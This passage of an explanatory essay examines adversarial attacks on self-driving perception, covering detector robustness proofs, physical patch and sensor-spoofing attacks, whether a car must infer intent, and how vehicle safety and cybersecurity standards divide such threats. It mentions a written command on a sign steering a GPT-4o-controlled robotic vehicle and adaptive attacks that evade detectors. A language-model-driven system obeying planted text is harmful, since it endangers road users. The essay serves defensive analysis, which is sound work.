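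### Why nobody runs this classifier

The search is difficult because there are so many possible images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. If the search may change each number by up to 4 in either direction, there are 9³⁰⁷² images to consider, a number with more than 2,900 digits. The search can stop at the first image that f accepts, but no known method reliably finds one when f is a deep network. A car's camera produces far larger images, and the search would have to finish within a fraction of a second.

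The proof can be used to check published claims because it converts a claim about detection into one about classification, where researchers have much more experience of what is achievable. For example, one detector's results implied 75 per cent accuracy against attacks of size 2.9 on small colour photographs. If that was true, the construction gives a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy against attacks of size 1.45, whereas the best robust classifier at the time reached 30 per cent.

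Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. None of the 12 papers mentioned such a breakthrough. More likely, the detectors were weaker than they seemed, since most of their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks. One paper allowed changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace a 3 with a 5.

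The implied classifier is slow, and Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled out that a slow classifier could be more robust than a fast one. But the construction uses the detector as it is, with no extra training data, and evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. On the same small photographs, they can already reach 100 per cent accuracy on attacked versions of their training images, and their errors come on new images.

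Results with mathematical guarantees also fit this view. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39 per cent against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and one detector reached 37 per cent against changes twice as large, which is about the difference the proof predicts.

### Patches, extra sensors and time

Tramèr's proof doesn't carry over directly to a patch on a van or a sticker on a sign, because it needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and patch size doesn't. Suppose an attacker puts a small patch in the top left corner of an image, and the search then changes a small patch in the bottom right corner. Each change is small, but a single patch covering both would be almost as large as the image. A detector could therefore be robust against any one patch of a given size and still accept a wrong label on an image with two. The number of changed pixels, wherever they are,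 is a valid distance, but a detector built for patches isn't claimed to withstand scattered changes, so it lacks the guarantee that the proof starts from.

Carlini and Wagner's lesson carries over better, because the developer of a physical attack can also take the detector into account. This is harder in the physical world. In the digital tests of PercepGuard, the smallest adaptive patch made the network mislabel the vehicle 73 per cent of the time. On the road, this fell to 46 per cent with the screen and 20 per cent with the projector, and the bounding boxes jumped about so much that PercepGuard caught every case. However, one team's attempt doesn't set an upper limit on what attackers can achieve. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes a patterned umbrella that lures camera drones towards it while keeping the false track consistent enough to pass checks of this type, and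 demonstrates the attack on commercial drones.

An extra sensor changes the problem more fundamentally, as long as the attacker can't tamper with it. Tramèr's proof still applies if x is the data from all the sensors and the attacker may alter only the camera data. A robust detector then implies a robust classifier that can also use the untouched sensor, and such a classifier is plausible. PercepGuard practically contains one. Its recurrent network, given the true speeds, still identified the disguised car as a vehicle in 99.4 per cent of cases, without any search. However, it only had to distinguish vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs, which is far easier than reading the number on a speed limit sign.

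The extra data help only while they are trustworthy. When the attacker controlled the camera, the lidar and the speed sensor, PercepGuard caught 73 per cent of attacks, compared with 86 per cent on real videos without speed data. Man and colleagues consider such an attack extremely difficult because the attacker must manipulate all three sensors in sync. That seems fair for a roadside attacker. Someone who has broken into the car's internal network could do it more easily, but might not need to fool the cameras.

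Checks over time can also catch some hiding attacks. *AdROD* (2026) describes a defence that predicts where each tracked object should appear next and puts the object on a watch list if it vanishes. In one physical test, a patch began to hide a stop sign from the network at frame 126, when the camera was close enough for the pattern to work. The defence was already tracking the sign, so it flagged the disappearance. The production cars that store a sign's position have similar protection. Neither approach helps if the pattern works from the moment the sign comes into range, because the car then has no earlier detection to rely on.

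## Whether the car needs to know intent

A detector that recognised every attack would help on the road only if it changed how the car drove, and in many of the cases so far, the car would have had no reason to drive differently.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the questions about novelty, danger, error and intent to ten cases. The last column shows whether the failure was in recognising the situation, choosing an action, or the fallback.

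| Case | New? | Dangerous? | Did the system err? | Error intended? | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six policies with a pedestrian near the path | Mostly not | Yes | Usually | No | Recognition or choice of action; the test can't separate them |
| Simulated road blocked by vehicles or hay bales | Yes | Yes | Often | No | Choice of action, at least when TransFuser++ detected the vehicle and planned to drive on |
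| Planners moved to German cities | Yes | Sometimes | Often | No | Choice of action, since the planners received everyone's true position |
| Waymo cars at freeway closures | Not known | Yes | Yes | No | Recognition in Phoenix; either or both in the Bay Area |
| Waymo car at a flooded road | Not known | Yes | Yes | No | Choice of action |
| Safety guard stops a simulated car in the oncoming lane | On some routes | Yes | Yes | No | Choice of action, then the fallback |
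| Novelty monitor misses an obstacle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Recognition, so no fallback begins |
| Altered stop sign and a production car | Slightly | At a real junction | Yes | Yes | Recognition |
| Written command and a small robotic vehicle | Yes | Yes | Usually, with GPT-4o | Yes | Choice of action |
| Truck disguised as a person | Yes | If the car behind brakes hard | Yes | Yes | Recognition |

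Researchers staged the last three cases, playing the attacker themselves, but intent is a poor guide to what failed. The production car failed to recognize a stop sign that someone had altered to hide it, and Waymo's cars failed to recognize ordinary closure signs in Phoenix. At the flooded road, the car detected the water and drove on, much as GPT-4o once noted the vehicle ahead and still followed the sign. An engineer would have to repair the same part of the system for both cases in each pair.

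The fallback fails in only one row, probably because most of these tests had no fallback to examine.

### Why the safe action depends on the road

The car receives sensor data x and has to choose an action a. Let s be the true state of the road, including what the people on it are about to do, and let H(a, s) be the harm that the action causes in that state. The best action is the one with the lowest expected harm:

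Σ_s P(s | x) · H(a, s).

Intent doesn't appear in H. If a lorry is coming along the crossing road, driving over the stop line is equally dangerous whatever covered the sign. Intent can affect P(s | x), but in the case of the handwritten boards, the car needs only the probability that the road is closed, which it can estimate without first deciding who put them up.

There is also a limit on how well any detector can infer intent. Suppose benign and malicious inputs are equally common and follow the distributions P and Q. A detector flags every input in some set S, so it wrongly flags a benign input with probability P(S) and misses a malicious one with probability 1 − Q(S). Its error rate is

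½ P(S) + ½ (1 − Q(S)) = ½ − ½ (Q(S) − P(S)).

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value that Q(S) − P(S) can reach for any choice of S. The lowest possible error rate is therefore

(1 − TV) / 2.

If TV is 0.2, even the best detector is wrong 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. These invented figures for traffic cones give that distance:

| What the camera shows | Left by a road crew | Left by a prankster |
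|---|---|---|
| A cone in a row of cones | 50% | 30% |
| A cone standing alone | 30% | 40% |
| A cone on its side | 20% | 30% |

The best rule flags the cones that stand alone or lie on their side. It catches 70 per cent of the pranks but also flags half of the crew's cones, so its error rate is (30 + 50)/2, or 40 per cent. A larger network can't do better, because the limit comes from the inputs. With n independent observations, the limit could fall as low as (1 − TV)ⁿ/2, which is 16 per cent when n is five, but five frames of the same cone are far from independent. An extra source of information, such as a record of roadworks, would help more.

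An attacker can also reduce the distance by copying what a crew does. In the extreme case, the attacker submits an ordinary image unchanged and hopes that the network gets it wrong. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, calls this the test set attack. P and Q are then identical, so TV is 0 and no detector can do better than chance. The paper defines an adversarial example as an input supplied by an adversary, so the same image can be an attack or not, depending on where it came from.

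The limit matters little when attacks leave clear traces. Some of the digital attacks in the previous section were easy to tell from clean images, so TV must have been close to 1. In those cases, the argument that the car doesn't need to know intent depends entirely on the claim that the safe action would be the same whether or not the input is malicious.

### Snow, stickers and stray cones

Snow on a stop sign is easy to distinguish from stickers in a camera image, so the limit on detection hardly applies. The car should still respond to both in the same way. If its map or memory contains the sign, it should stop at the junction. Otherwise, it should approach slowly enough to give way.

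Snow calls for a lower speed because it makes the road slippery. From 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 16 metres to stop, and one that manages only 2 m/s² on a slippery surface needs 48. This reason to slow down would still hold if a vandal had packed the snow onto the sign, because the road would be just as slippery.

A snow-covered stop sign and a stickered one are less alike when the stickers make the car read a speed limit. Snow leaves the car without information, a gap it may detect, but the stickers give it false information with no obvious sign of error. Even this difference doesn't depend on intent, since a network can also misread a clean sign with high confidence.

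In the cone example, knowing the intent would not help the car. If crews and pranksters are equally common, the figures above imply that a road crew left 43 per cent of the cones that stand alone (30 out of 70). Suppose that 30 per cent of the crew's lone cones mark a hole and none of the prankster's do. The chance that a lone cone marks a hole is then 13 per cent, so the car should go round it if it safely can. If the car learned that a prankster had left the cone, it would still have to go round, because it can't move the cone out of its way.

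The argument is weaker when the prankster is still there. Someone who steps in front of a car may be crossing the road or trying to trap the car and rob the passenger. The car should wait in the first case, but in the second it might do better to reverse away if the road behind is clear. Here intent affects what happens next, so it is part of s. Driving software already predicts whether a pedestrian will cross, and predicting a robbery is a harder version of the same task. The car would still need to predict what the person will do, rather than judge whether an object is malicious.

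Intent also affects how much one clue confirms another. Two signs announcing a closure are normally better evidence than one, but an attacker who put up the first may have put up the second to match it. A car can allow for this without identifying an attacker, by giving less weight to agreement between things that one person could have placed.

### If an attacker can knock the sign down

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that attackers would use subtle stickers, because knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Cars must handle missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down, some junctions never had the sign they needed, and no detector finds every sign. A car that handles a missing sign safely is therefore also protected against stickers that hide one.

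One reply is that human drivers notice a fallen sign and a road crew replaces it, whereas stickers that resemble graffiti could stay up for weeks and affect only automated cars. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack can last longer and be easier to deny. But they answer that attackers rarely need to be subtle, and that one who can't be will use something cruder.

Another reply is that knocking down a sign can't make a car brake for a sign that doesn't exist or read a higher speed limit. An attacker could do both with a counterfeit sign, but people would see that too. The pictures that made production cars display false signs didn't look like real signs to most people, so people would be less likely to recognize the attack.

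These replies show why someone might prefer stickers. They don't undermine the advice to design for missing signs, but they show that it is incomplete, because a car that can handle a missing sign may still obey a false one.

### How an attacker defeats an average

Suppose a policy encounters signs in 10,000 equally common combinations of light, wear and angle, and misreads them in one. Its failure rate is 0.01 per cent, so 1,000 cars that each pass a random sign would make 0.1 errors on average. If an attacker discovers the bad combination and reproduces it at a busy junction, 1,000 cars will make 1,000 errors there, 10,000 times the number expected from random signs.

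Finding a weakness can be easy. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network for reading handwritten digits that had withstood many attempts to break it with small changes to each pixel. When they drew random lines across the images instead, they needed a median of six tries to cause an error, without knowing the network's internals. They also cite an artificial classification problem in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the network misclassified fewer than one input in 100 million.

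Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors' view, given in the paper's main text, that a network is less secure if it makes more errors on ordinary inputs. He replied that the number of errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many networks. A network that made very few errors could still be easy to attack if those errors followed a predictable pattern. Goodfellow's criteria are particularly relevant to a fleet whose cars run the same software.

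Benign failures can also repeat, as Waymo's did at freeway closures. But an attacker, unlike roadworks, can move to where the cars perform worst.

A defence against attacks may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so whether it is worth having depends partly on how common attacks are expected to be. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended network was better overall than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. Attacks on road signs are surely much rarer than that. But this comparison treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error caused by an attack did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold would fall to about one input in 13,000.

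### After the drive

Investigators can gather evidence that the car couldn't. They can take the tape off the sign, look at images from cars that passed earlier, and ask the road authority whether it sent a crew. This evidence may almost settle which of the two explanations is right, even if they were nearly indistinguishable from the camera image alone.

Whether someone altered a sign on purpose affects the repair. If snow covered the sign, engineers can train the network on more snowy signs, but an attacker might respond to the retrained network with a new pattern. If the alteration was deliberate, the police have someone to look for, and the company should also inspect nearby signs and warn other manufacturers whose cars might misread the same pattern.

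The cause can affect reporting too. American rules require companies to report certain crashes, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), so an altered sign that misleads a car without causing a crash may never appear in those reports. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets cybersecurity conditions for vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers must keep data for analysing attempted attacks and report at least once a year on what their monitoring found, including new attacks, so someone has to decide which events were attacks.

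The company shouldn't make that decision alone. A manufacturer whose car misread a slightly damaged sign has an interest in blaming a vandal, so a regulator needs the images and logs as well as the company's explanation.

### How the standards divide the problem

Road-vehicle standards divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers systems that have no such fault but still aren't good enough for the situation. Its current edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats. For attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities, its introduction refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for managing cybersecurity risks over a vehicle's lifetime. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to systems that use AI.

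| Document | Current version | Snow on a stop sign | Stickers meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | Covered | Excluded if they count as a cybersecurity threat |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | First edition, 2021 | Not covered | Covered if the network's weakness counts as a security vulnerability |
| UN Regulation 155 | Text with Supplement 3, January 2025 | Not covered | Not named, but manufacturers must consider any other relevant risk |
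| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, 2024 | Covered if an AI system reads the sign | Partly covered, as a question of robustness |

Adversarial examples usually fall under cybersecurity, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), though the review argues that work on ISO 21448 should consider them too. The fit with cybersecurity is awkward because someone who puts stickers on a sign never touches the car's electronics. Regulation 155 lists many threats, including stolen encryption keys and false radio messages, but not altered road signs. The closest entries cover interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, and the example given is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. However, UNECE defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include a network that misreads a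 sign with stickers on it.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), doesn't settle whether the car needs to know intent. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) credit it with the most complete guidance on risks specific to machine learning, including poor robustness. But the ISO document's introduction explains how it relates to five other publications, which don't include the cybersecurity standard.

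New editions may not change this division soon. The next edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, and ISO's listed scope still excludes cybersecurity threats. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work on the second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 to start in 2026 and last at least three years, with no change of scope. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the changes to Regulation 155 that a UN working party was reviewing in September 2026 concerned matters such as vehicles built in several stages.

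The division by cause works well for a stolen encryption key, which has no benign counterpart, but badly for a weakness that both weather and people can trigger. If a teenager decorates a stop sign with tape, not thinking of cars, the result belongs under ISO 21448, but the same tape applied to mislead cars probably belongs under ISO/SAE 21434. A company with separate safety and security teams could test the same weakness twice, or each team could leave it to the other.

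Pavlitska and colleagues propose that safety and security teams start from a weakness in the network and analyse it together. If the weakness is poor performance on unfamiliar inputs, the safety team considers a car that fails to detect an object in unseen conditions, while the security team considers an attacker who puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car. The researchers rate the security risk as high and suggest more varied training data and novelty detection, which would also address the safety hazard. An earlier paper, *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021), similarly uses the process from ISO 21448 to work out what happens when an attacker compromises a sensor.

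The ratings by Pavlitska and colleagues are their own judgements and are not backed by experiments. A joint analysis also can't replace tests against an attacker who adapts, because a car that handles a thousand naturally damaged signs may still misread one designed to fool its network. Tests with natural damage and tests with attacks can use the same pass criterion, such as whether the car stops at the line.
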